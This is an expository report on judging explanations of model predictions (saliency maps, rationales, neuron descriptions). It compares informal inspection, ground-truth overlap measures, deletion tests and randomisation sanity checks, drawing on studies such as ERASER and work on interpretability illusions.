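# Judging explanations of model predictions: informal inspection, comparison with ground truth, and human evaluation

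## What makes an explanation good, and three ways to check

An explanation of a model's prediction is an account of why the model gave a certain output, in terms a person can understand. The models are machine-learning systems, programs that learn from examples to turn an input into an output, such as a scan into a diagnosis or a film review into a label. A large model contains millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them why the model classified one scan as cancer and not the next. Researchers have therefore invented many methods for producing explanations, and each method raises the question of whether its explanations are good.

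This definition is close to the one used in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations. The part about understandable terms comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). The review's definition also covers explanations of how a model works as a whole, while this report deals with single predictions.

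Explanations of single predictions take a few common forms. A feature attribution gives each part of the input, such as a word or a pixel, a score for its importance to the output. As Sun (2026) explains in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, some methods obtain these scores by masking one part at a time and measuring how the output changes. Others calculate the gradient, which is the sensitivity of the output to a very small change in each part, and others fit a simple model that imitates the complicated one near the input. For an image, the scores form a heat map over the pixels, called a saliency map. A rationale is the set of words in a text that a person or a model marks, without scores, as the reason for a label. A written explanation consists of ordinary sentences, which a model may produce before, after or together with its answer. This form includes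 the reasoning that a language model writes out before answering.

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) opens with the example of a developer who trains a neural network to detect cancer in X-rays from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The centre's images contain many more cancers. If the centre also prints a small timestamp in the top-left corner of each image, the network may learn to rely on it. The timestamp is a spurious cue, an input feature that predicts the label in the data for an irrelevant reason. A developer who knew about the timestamp could run the same scan with and without it and compare the outputs. But for almost any real dataset, nobody can list all such artefacts in advance. Developers therefore produce saliency maps and check whether they highlight areas that should be irrelevant. This check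 works only if the maps show what the network really used.

The example is invented, but it closely resembles real cases. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to find COVID-19 in chest X-rays. As in several published systems, the positive and negative images came from different sources. Saliency maps frequently highlighted the laterality markers, which tell left from right on a film and differed in style between the sources. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, later trained networks on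 whole chest X-rays to recognise five conditions. For every condition, the networks did better on images with the lungs removed than on images of the lungs alone. Part of this may have a legitimate explanation, since an enlarged heart lies outside the lungs, but the result also held for pneumonia, which affects the lungs themselves.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what caused the model's output. If the network relies on a timestamp in the image, a faithful saliency map highlights the timestamp. Plausibility is how convincing or sensible an explanation looks to people. A radiologist expects the map to highlight a suspicious mass, and a map that does so is plausible regardless of what the network used. Usefulness is how much an explanation improves what a person can do, such as predicting the model's output or catching its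 errors. Sun treats the three as separate dimensions and calls usefulness "utility". An explanation can have any one of them without the other two.

An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is dangerous. If the network relies on the timestamp but the map highlights a mass in the lung, the doctor will trust the system more, even though it will fail at the next hospital. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case, because legal consequences depend on it.

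As an example of an explanation that is only faithful, suppose the network has picked up a faint difference in how the two hospitals' machines compress their images, and the explanation correctly lists the image frequencies involved. An imaging engineer could follow the list, but it would make no sense to the doctor at the bedside, who could do nothing with it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a faithful explanation can be too technical to support a decision. They add that plausibility depends on the reader's expertise, since a lay person may find an explanation full of medical terms convincing where a doctor notices the flawed reasoning.

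Jacovi and Goldberg construct a case in which explanations are useful but neither faithful nor plausible. A system highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. The punctuation is not a faithful explanation, because the marks are chosen at random, and users find it absurd. They therefore distrust the wrong answers and perform better with the system than without it. The case is fictional and extreme, but in ordinary studies too, *any* correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' performance, whether or not the explanations reflect real causes.

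Which of the three matters most depends on the explanation's purpose. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) lists several users who need faithfulness. A clinician wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medical evidence. A developer tracing an error will fix the wrong thing if the explanation is unfaithful. American lenders must by law give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the refusal, and those reasons have to be the real ones. None of these users can expect perfect faithfulness, because an explanation simplifies and therefore loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

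Faithfulness is also the hardest of the three to check. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot recognise it by looking, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. A saliency map that highlights only a timestamp looks wrong to a radiologist, but it may accurately show what a bad network relies on. Nauta and colleagues stress that visual inspection cannot distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the explanation method.

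### Three ways of judging, and who does the judging

In *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020), Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues at IBM Research reviewed fifty papers on explaining models that process language. They found little agreement on how to evaluate explanations, and sorted the approaches they saw into three main categories.

Danilevsky and colleagues call the first way "informal examination"; this report calls it informal inspection. It means looking at some example explanations and judging whether they make sense, with no fixed measure or test. In the papers, this usually meant discussing how well a few explanations matched human intuition, sometimes beside the output of a rival method. Danilevsky and colleagues credit it with no particular advantage, and their tally puts it in the same column as no evaluation. For the X-ray network, it would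 mean printing a dozen saliency maps and remarking that most highlight the lungs.

Ground-truth comparison scores explanations by how well they match a reference answer fixed beforehand. Its advantage is that it yields a number. Two common measures are precision, the share of the highlighted features that belong to the reference, and recall, the share of the reference that the explanation highlights. If the reference is a timestamp of 100 pixels and an explanation highlights 200 pixels, 80 of them on the timestamp, precision is 80/200, or 0.4, and recall is 80/100, or 0.8. Danilevsky and colleagues caution that the reference may be of poor quality or may be only one of several valid explanations. They recommend using several annotators, reporting how much they agree, and scoring at more than one level of detail, for instance by phrases as well as by single words.

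Another difficulty is where the reference comes from. If the reference is a radiologist's outline of the tumour but the network relies on the timestamp, a perfectly faithful map scores zero. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agreement with human judgement supports only an explanation's plausibility. They build their own references by planting causes in the data, so they know what a successful model must have used. "Ground truth" therefore covers two quite different standards, people's reasons and known causes.

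Human evaluation is a planned study in which people rate explanations or do a task with them. Danilevsky and colleagues consider it more direct than comparison with ground truth. It avoids the assumption that there is a single good explanation and the need to measure how similar two explanations are. But people's responses are subjective and vary, so a study again needs several participants and needs to report how much they agree (the studies in the survey had between 1 and 25 participants). What a study measures depends on what the participants do. Ratings of how sensible a saliency map looks are evidence of its plausibility. If radiologists instead make diagnoses with and without the maps, the difference in their error rates is evidence of the maps' usefulness.

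An older scheme, from Doshi-Velez and Kim, instead sorts evaluations into three levels by who takes part and how close the task is to real use.

- *Application-grounded* evaluation puts real users on real tasks, such as doctors diagnosing patients. It directly tests what the system is for, and so gives the strongest evidence of success, but it takes much time and effort. An important baseline is how well explanations written by humans help other humans with the same task.
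- *Human-grounded* evaluation uses simplified tasks, which lay people can do. It is cheaper, draws on a larger pool of participants, and suits general questions about quality. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and its explanation, or say what would have to change for the output to change.
- *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people and relies on some formal proxy for quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly once human studies have validated the kind of model or proxy in question, or where a method is immature or an experiment on people would be unethical.

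Human evaluation in the survey's sense covers the first two levels. Ground-truth comparison belongs to the third, at least during scoring, even if people supplied the reference answers earlier. Informal inspection does not properly fit the scheme, which Doshi-Velez and Kim offered as a replacement for evaluation based on the principle "you'll know it when you see it". They granted that principle some merit, because an explanation that makes sense to people has passed a first test on the right subjects.

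The levels do not correspond one to one with the three qualities either. In a simulation task, people use an explanation to predict the model's output. This measures something a person can do, so it counts as a test of usefulness. But an explanation that helps people predict the output presumably carries some information about the model, and Jacovi and Goldberg accordingly list simulation among the ways researchers have tried to assess faithfulness.

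### Deletion tests

Deletion tests, a large family of checks, fall outside the survey's three categories. They remove the features an explanation ranks highest and measure how the output changes. They need neither participants nor a reference answer, so they belong to the functionally-grounded level. Danilevsky and colleagues cover them separately, under "other operation-specific techniques".

Suppose a saliency map highlights the timestamp, and blanking out that corner lowers the predicted probability of cancer from 0.95 to 0.40. The drop of 0.55 is the map's *comprehensiveness*, and a large drop counts in its favour. The companion measure, *sufficiency*, keeps only the highlighted features and blanks out everything else, and here a small drop is good. Write s(x) for the model's score on the full input x and R for the highlighted features. Then:

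comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

For heat maps, the usual variant removes pixels step by step, starting with the most important, and plots the model's score. A small area under this curve means the score dropped sharply early on, as it should if the ranking is right. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, report that researchers still often assess faithfulness this way, and they train an explanation method directly to do well on such curves. They also call verifying attribution maps an open research question.

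A small example shows why it is still open. Zhou and colleagues consider an OR function, whose output is 1 if at least one of two features is active, and an input on which both are. If either feature is removed, the other keeps the output at 1. By this test, whichever feature is removed first appears useless, although the two together determine the output completely and removing both changes it to 0. The same would happen in the X-ray case if the cancer centre also printed its logo on every image and the network predicted cancer from either mark. A map that highlighted the timestamp would be showing a real cause, even though blanking out the timestamp alone would not change the prediction.

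Real data contain plenty of such redundancy. In *TempShap* (2026), a study of explanations for forecasting models, two inputs were equally noisy copies of one signal, and a method that removed one input at a time assigned the pair only about half of its joint value. The problem arises because such tests assume, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, that the parts of an input contribute independently. Removing features in groups would expose the OR function, but d features have 2^d possible groups. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) puts the practical limit for exact Shapley values, a kind of attribution that takes every group into account, at about 20 features, and an X-ray has far more pixels than that.

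Retraining does not make the deletion test reliable. If a developer erases the timestamp from all the images and trains a new network, that network may reach the same accuracy from the tumours, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the old one had never used the timestamp. Deletion can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, as Sun notes, so the output may change because the input is unusual. Language models pose a further problem because, according to Herrewijnen and colleagues, they may still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word has been deleted.

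Even where deletion causes no such accidents, the measures can contradict each other. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a model of four features whose score on the full input is 20. Three explanations each pick out two features as the most important:

| Features picked out | Score with only these kept | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score with these removed | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
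|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 19 | 6 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 13 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 14 | 1 | 19 |

Sufficiency ranks the explanation that highlights features 2 and 3 first, while comprehensiveness ranks the one that highlights features 3 and 4 first. A third measure, infidelity, compares each feature's attribution score with the drop in the model's score when only that feature is removed. The four drops are 12, 3, 2 and 1. The explanation that puts features 1 and 2 on top has these same values as its attribution scores, so infidelity ranks it first, although both other measures rank it last. The rankings differ because the measures test different things. Comprehensiveness tests whether the model's score would fall without certain features, sufficiency tests whether those features alone would maintain it, and infidelity tests whether each attribution score matches its own drop.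 A developer who wants to know if an explanation is faithful has to decide which of these to test.

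## Informal inspection, and experiments on what it misses

Unlike deletion tests, informal inspection doesn't require a developer to choose a measure. In a research paper, the authors usually choose the examples themselves, compare the explanations with their own idea of a good reason, and report their impression.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe a typical case. A heat map for a photograph of a cat highlights the ears, and the viewer naturally concludes that the network recognises cats mainly by their ears. Nobody said beforehand what would count as a failure, and the viewer would probably have accepted whiskers, eyes or the outline of the body just as readily.

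The choice of examples leaves more room for error. If a method highlights the right object in only 30% of photographs, a researcher who tries 40 photographs can expect about 12 good maps, enough to fill a figure. Readers who see only those maps cannot tell the method from one that always works. Leavitt and Morcos warn that people pick such examples unintentionally as well as on purpose. They also compare visual inspection to a Rorschach test, in which people's descriptions of an inkblot reveal their own preoccupations. Drawing the examples at random would prevent selective choice, but people could still read what they hoped for into the maps.

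The choice of colours also affects what a viewer can see in a map. Many methods give positive scores to pixels that raise the output and negative scores to pixels that lower it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) drew their maps once with different colours for positive and negative scores and once showing only the size of each score. In the second version, a pixel that strongly lowers the output for "cat" looks the same as one that strongly raises it.

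### What a sensible look can mean

In the X-ray example, the network relies either on the tumour or on the hospital's timestamp, and the saliency map either reflects this or does not. That makes four cases:

| | The map is faithful | The map is unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **The network relies on the tumour** | It highlights the tumour and looks sensible. | It highlights something else. Another suspicious area would look sensible, and the timestamp would look wrong. |
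| **The network relies on the timestamp** | It highlights the timestamp and looks wrong. | It highlights something else. The tumour would look sensible, and an empty corner would look wrong. |

A faithful map looks sensible if the network is sound and wrong if the network is faulty, but an unfaithful map can look either way for both kinds of network. A developer therefore cannot tell from a wrong-looking map whether to repair the network or replace the explanation method, or from a sensible-looking map whether either needs attention.

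The table also makes inspection look more reliable than it is, because it assumes that the viewer knows which reasons are sensible. A network may use legitimate evidence that the viewer does not expect, such as an enlarged heart in a task that seems to be about the lungs, and then even a faithful map of a sound network looks wrong.

Inspection could still provide some evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Suppose, purely for illustration, that faithful explanations look sensible 80% of the time and unfaithful ones 70% of the time. The faithful ones fall short of 100% because some networks really do rely on odd things. If a developer starts out thinking that a method is as likely to be faithful as not, and then sees one sensible map, the probability that the method is faithful becomes

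(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.75 ≈ 0.53

One sensible map raised the developer's probability that the method is faithful from 50% to 53%. Suppose the developer instead draws ten images at random, and the method is either faithful on all of them or on none. A faithful method will typically give eight sensible maps out of ten, which raises the probability from 50% to only about 56%. Ten out of ten would raise it to 79%. But if the developer searched through many maps and kept ten sensible ones, the probability stays at 50%, since either kind of method could have supplied them.

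Inspection would be much more informative if unfaithful explanations looked sensible only 10% of the time. A single sensible map would then raise the probability that the explanation is faithful from 50% to 89%. So the value of inspection depends largely on how often an explanation looks sensible when it does not reflect what the model learned. In ordinary use nobody can measure this, because nobody knows which explanations are unfaithful. Experimenters can measure it by explaining a network that has learned nothing.

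### Saliency maps of networks with random weights

Adebayo and colleagues took a network that classifies photographs and replaced its weights, the numbers it had learned in training, with random ones. They began with the layers nearest the output and worked back towards the image in 17 steps, drawing new saliency maps of the same picture after each step. At the end, nothing the network had learned was left. A map that is any help in debugging the network should by then look very different. The methods fared as follows:

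| Method | How it scores a pixel | What happened to the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | By how much a tiny change in the pixel changes the output | They changed |
| GradCAM | By a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, weighted by gradients | They changed |
| Guided BackProp | Like the gradient, but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network | They stayed the same |
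| Guided GradCAM | By multiplying the GradCAM and Guided BackProp scores | They stayed the same |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | By multiplying the pixel's value by its gradient, or by an average of gradients | They looked similar, but the signs of the scores changed |

The photograph showed a bird, and its shape remained visible in the maps in the last row after several rounds of randomisation. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores and ranked the pixels by size alone, the old and new rankings were still similar. When they kept the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. Someone judging by eye would have seen the same bird and missed this change.

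In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the labels of the training images instead of the weights, and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images. They point out that if an explanation of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot have explained how the scan relates to the diagnosis. For handwritten digits, Guided BackProp still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients also preserved the digit's shape, and they thought an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

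They traced the effect to two causes. One is the multiplication of the gradient by the input. In an image of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their product with any gradient is zero. Only the digit can receive a nonzero score, so its shape appears on the map even if the gradients are random numbers.

The other cause is the structure of image networks. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a very small one, which slides a single filter of 3 × 3 weights over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which nearby filter positions gave a positive result. This pattern is constant across a uniform area, so all the pixels there receive the same score. The pattern changes at the edge of an object, so the edge stands out. This happens even when the filter's weights are random.

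Edge detectors, which mark sharp changes of brightness in a picture and use no trained model, produced images strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. People recognise objects by their edges, so they are likely to find such a map convincing.

### The dispute over the randomisation checks

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, dispute what these tests prove about particular methods, arguing that the result depends on the images. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. An untrained network may also respond to the digit because nothing else is there. The maps for the two networks would then look alike even if the explanation method worked perfectly. Many standard photographs raise the same problem because they show one object in the centre.

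Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should attend to something that an untrained one would not single out. In one task, each image showed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The maps of an untrained network highlighted both photographs. After training, the Guided BackProp and plain gradient maps highlighted only the espresso. In another task, the network had to detect whether half of a digit was missing, and the Guided BackProp maps again changed with training. They conclude that Guided BackProp may have failed the original test because of the images. They also worry that the test is too weak to choose between the two methods if both pass on a suitable task. Their evidence is largely example maps, but they built the tasks so that they knew which part of the image mattered.

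Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) began *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* by noting that Guided BackProp does badly in the randomisation test but clearly beat the gradient in a deletion test that blurred the highest-ranked regions. We cannot tell from these conflicting results alone which test is wrong, and Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurring makes images partly implausible. But they also found two flaws in the randomisation test.

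The first concerns how the test measures similarity. A common measure, the structural similarity index, compares two maps A and B patch by patch and includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. If both maps are random noise, the covariance is about zero and the factor becomes very small. The test reads low similarity as a good sign, so a method that outputs pure noise gets an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks do resemble noise, which may explain part of their success.

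The second flaw is that randomising the weights in the top layers leaves much of the network's response intact. Strong signals from the untouched lower layers tend to dominate the effects of the random layers. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. In one such network, Binder and colleagues randomised a layer and found that the scores for the 1,000 possible labels were still clearly correlated with the original scores. If the network has barely changed, a faithful explanation should stay nearly the same. Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should respond to the model's weights, but want researchers to use the test only to pass or fail methods, never to rank those that pass.

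Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in two ways in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One version reduces noise by averaging the maps of 50 slightly altered copies of each image, and randomises the layers from the bottom up. This made gradient-based methods look worse, as Binder and colleagues' argument would predict, but the gap between the best and worst methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network. The other randomises the whole network and uses entropy to measure how much more disordered the map's scores become, instead of comparing the maps directly. None of the ten explanation methods was best on every combination of network and images, and none produced maps as disordered as a random map after the network was randomised.

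The original check is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a new image classifier with built-in saliency maps, randomises its layers step by step, and finds that the maps change a great deal. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The check cannot establish this, because a map could depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

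This criticism doesn't make inspection more trustworthy, because the dispute is about which methods should have failed the tests. If Yona and Greenfeld are right, the maps of the digits looked sensible because there was little else in the images to highlight, and maps from a network that had learned nothing would have looked just as sensible to a viewer.

### A neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset

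Inspection has a similar weakness with text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied a common way of finding out what a single unit, or neuron, in a network responds to. The researcher feeds in many sentences, picks the ten that activate the neuron most strongly and looks for what they have in common. The paper applied this method to BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into 768 numbers, each the activation of one neuron in its last layer. The method explains a part of the model rather than a single prediction, but people judge the result in the same informal way.

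Neuron 221 responded most strongly to different kinds of sentences in different datasets. Among questions from the website Quora, it responded most to those about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In Wikipedia, it responded most to sentences about historical events, or perhaps to sentences beginning with a date. In novels, the top sentences described people taking documents, business cards or walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. A researcher who looked only at the Quora questions would naturally have reported a neuron for song titles.

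Bolukbasi and colleagues then tested how easily people find such patterns. They gave annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them how each set had come about. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron. Others contained the top sentences for a random direction, an arbitrary mixture of all the neurons, and the rest were sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
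|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random choice | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The annotators rarely found patterns in random sentences, so sentences that activate the same neuron do have something in common. But sentences that activate a random mixture of neurons have something in common just as often, so a clear pattern is no evidence that the neuron has a special role. The patterns also changed with the source of the text. Across four datasets, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

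The researchers' explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest in any given direction are therefore often close to each other and share a topic, and in another dataset they come from a different part of the space. Some of the error came from the annotators, who averaged between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per set. A few directions also seemed to keep a meaning across all four datasets. But reading the top ten sentences is a poor way to find these directions, because sentences usually involve several concepts and may share one that is unrelated to the direction.

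A fixed rule picked the ten sentences, so the researchers could not have cherry-picked them. The choice of dataset was enough to produce the illusion. Agreement between annotators did not prevent it either, because two people can agree on what ten sentences have in common and both be wrong about the neuron.

### Plausible explanations of untrained language models

Modern language models have too many internal features for people to examine, so researchers have automated the inspection. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a model's activations as combinations of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A language model reads text on which a feature is active and writes a description, such as "names of cities". It then uses the description to judge whether markers in other texts correctly show where the feature is active. The description gets a high score if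 these judgments are usually correct.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to language models with 70 million to about 7 billion weights. They compared each trained model with versions with random weights, scoring 100 features from every autoencoder. In many settings, the random models' features scored about as well as the trained models'. The gap was narrower for larger models. As a control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of words, and the scores were close to chance.

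These descriptions may be accurate. A random network can preserve much of the structure of its input, so one of its features may really respond to the single word that its description names. Heap and colleagues found that features of random models tended to respond to one or a few words. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The score did not reflect this difference. A high score shows that a description fits the feature, but gives little evidence that the model learned the feature in training.

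*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) draws a general lesson from such results. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of the brain whose signals predicted the emotions. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, 200 tests of pure noise produce about ten false positives.

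The paper reproduces the effect with a BERT model whose weights are random. On 300 sentences from film reviews, the model's activations had "significant" correlations with whether a review was positive. A correction for multiple tests would remove these correlations, but it would not remove other errors. A simple classifier trained on the same activations predicted the sentiment better than chance, because even a random network's activations retain some information about the words. A fair test is therefore whether the explanation does better on the trained network than on random ones, rather than better than chance.

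*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends running every explanation method on randomised networks too. Twenty of them are enough for a basic statistical test, because the probability that the trained network gives a stronger result than all twenty by chance is at most 1/21, or just under 5%. The paper calls this a low bar, however. Even when the trained network passes, several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. For example, the X-ray network could rely on either a timestamp or a logo, and an explanation based on either mark would account for its predictions.

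### Claims that can turn out to be wrong

Leavitt and Morcos's main remedy is to make claims falsifiable by stating what observation would show them to be wrong. "The map shows that the network looks at the ears" is hard to refute, so a better claim would be that covering the ears lowers the score for "cat" by more than covering other patches of the same size. Testing this has the same weaknesses as other deletion tests, but the result can contradict the claim. Swapping the laterality markers in the COVID-19 X-rays was a test of this kind.

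Leavitt and Morcos argue that researchers too often leave two assumptions unchecked. The first is that the explanation method reflects real properties of the model, which the randomisation tests address. The second is that the examples represent the model's general behaviour. They illustrate the second with a neuron that responds most strongly to images of random noise. A program that computes the "ideal" image for this neuron may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the noise that activates it. They warn that a vivid picture can give a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate.

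*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies their standard of falsifiability to recent research that intervenes on a model's internal parts. It judges that this research offers refutable hypotheses more often than earlier approaches did, but rates those hypotheses as only weakly to moderately falsifiable. To make a properly falsifiable claim about a fault in a model, researchers would have to name a part whose role is stable, predict what will happen when someone changes it, and say what counts as success. "Neuron 221 detects song titles" would fail the first requirement, since the neuron's apparent role changed with the text.

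### What looking is good for

Inspection has revealed real faults in models. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found an image classifier that relied on a copyright tag to recognise pictures of horses. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was reacting to small movements of his questioners.

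A copyright tag is close to ideal for this kind of discovery because it is visible and obviously has nothing to do with horses. A developer who sees it highlighted can erase it from one picture, paste it into another, and check whether the predictions change. In the four-case table, a wrong-looking map could mean that either the network or the explanation was at fault, and this experiment shows which. The saliency maps of the COVID-19 networks were useful in the same way.

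Inspection works much less well when people cannot see a cue or do not recognise it as irrelevant, as with a faint trace of how a hospital's machine compresses its images. Success with a conspicuous tag also does not show how often users would notice a cue that nobody had warned them about, and user studies are needed to measure that. If all the maps look sensible, the developer has nothing to follow up, even though the network may still be flawed.

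Critics of inspection accept it as a source of ideas. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements because such work aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them. Leavitt and Morcos likewise want researchers to start from intuition, and would choose an intuitive method over an unintuitive one if the two were otherwise equal. They add that an explanation method need not test a hypothesis itself if it suggests one that other methods can test.

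The test needs fresh data, because the examples that suggested a pattern are bound to fit it. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore advise researchers to use several datasets. In their own study, looking at sentences from Wikipedia was enough to cast doubt on the idea that one neuron represented song titles.

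## Comparison with reasons marked by people

In the most common form of ground-truth comparison, people mark the words or image regions that justify a label, and researchers measure how much an explanation's highlights overlap with those marks. This sets the standard before anyone sees the explanation, whereas someone who inspects a heat map decides what counts as sensible only after seeing it.

### Measures of overlap

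Suppose a model labels this sentence from a film review as positive: "The plot drags, but the acting is superb and deeply moving." Annotators mark three words as the reason, "superb", "deeply" and "moving". The explanation marks four, "plot", "acting", "superb" and "moving". Two words coincide, which gives:

precision = 2/4 = 0.50

recall = 2/3 ≈ 0.67

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.57

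intersection over union (IoU) = words marked by both / words marked by either = 2/5 = 0.40

F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low, so an explanation cannot get a high score by highlighting everything. Marking all eleven words would raise recall to 1 but lower precision to 0.27, for an F1 of 0.43. For a single sentence, IoU and F1 always rank explanations in the same order. But researchers often count an explanation as a match only if its IoU is above 0.5, and by that rule this one would get no credit.

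Many methods score every word instead of marking some of them. Researchers then gradually lower a cut-off, calculate precision and recall at each step, and report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The AUPRC equals 1 if every word people marked outranks every word they left unmarked. For images, a catalogue of evaluation methods from the German research centre DFKI describes a simpler test called the pointing game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixels lie inside the region people outlined.

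As with the timestamp and the radiologist's outline, these measures give low scores to an explanation that correctly identifies a spurious cue. If the model relied only on a website's name at the end of the review, an explanation that highlighted only that name would score 0 on precision, recall, F1 and IoU. An explanation that highlighted "superb", "deeply" and "moving" would score 1 on all four, although those words had no influence on the output.

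### The ERASER benchmark

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combines seven datasets that include human rationales so that researchers can compare methods on the same texts. The table gives the average length in tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and how much annotators agreed on what to mark.

| Dataset | What the model decides | Tokens | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
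| Evidence Inference | Whether a clinical trial found that a treatment raised or lowered an outcome, or had no significant effect | 4,761 | not measured |
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes/no question about a Wikipedia passage | 3,583 | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Whether a review is positive | 774 | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Whether an answer to a question about a text is true | 303 | 0.73 |
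| CoS-E | Which of five answers fits a common-sense question | 28 | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither | 16 | 0.74 |

Kappa corrects agreement for chance. If two annotators each mark a random 10% of the words, they will still agree on about 82% of the words, mostly by leaving the same ones unmarked. If they actually agree on 93%, kappa is (0.93 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.61. DeYoung and colleagues consider the agreement in ERASER substantial or better, but some figures are based on little data. For FEVER, members of their team re-marked 24 documents and compared the result with the existing marks.

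Many of the original annotators had marked enough evidence to justify the label, but not all of it, so an explanation loses precision when it finds valid evidence they left unmarked. DeYoung and colleagues therefore paid for complete marks on parts of three datasets. Freelancers needed about 5 minutes for a film review, at $8.50 an hour. Medical professionals needed 31 minutes for an article about a clinical trial, at about $13 per article. Crowd workers took 21 minutes on average for a BoolQ passage and received $1.50, an unintentionally low rate. In the film reviews, the complete marks covered 19% of the text, compared with 7% to 9% for the original marks.

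To compare explanation methods, DeYoung and colleagues applied several to the same trained model. One used attention, the weights that the network itself gives to words when it combines them. Another was LIME, which removes words at random and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. On the film reviews, agreement with people put the three methods in the opposite order from the deletion test:

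| Method | Agreement with people (AUPRC) | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Gradient | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| LIME | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Random scores | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Attention agreed best with people on five of the seven datasets but had lower comprehensiveness than LIME and the plain gradient on all seven. LIME has an advantage in a deletion test because it also works by deletion. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2022), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, object that such tests implicitly treat one kind of explanation as the truth. But the plain gradient also beat attention, and it deletes nothing.

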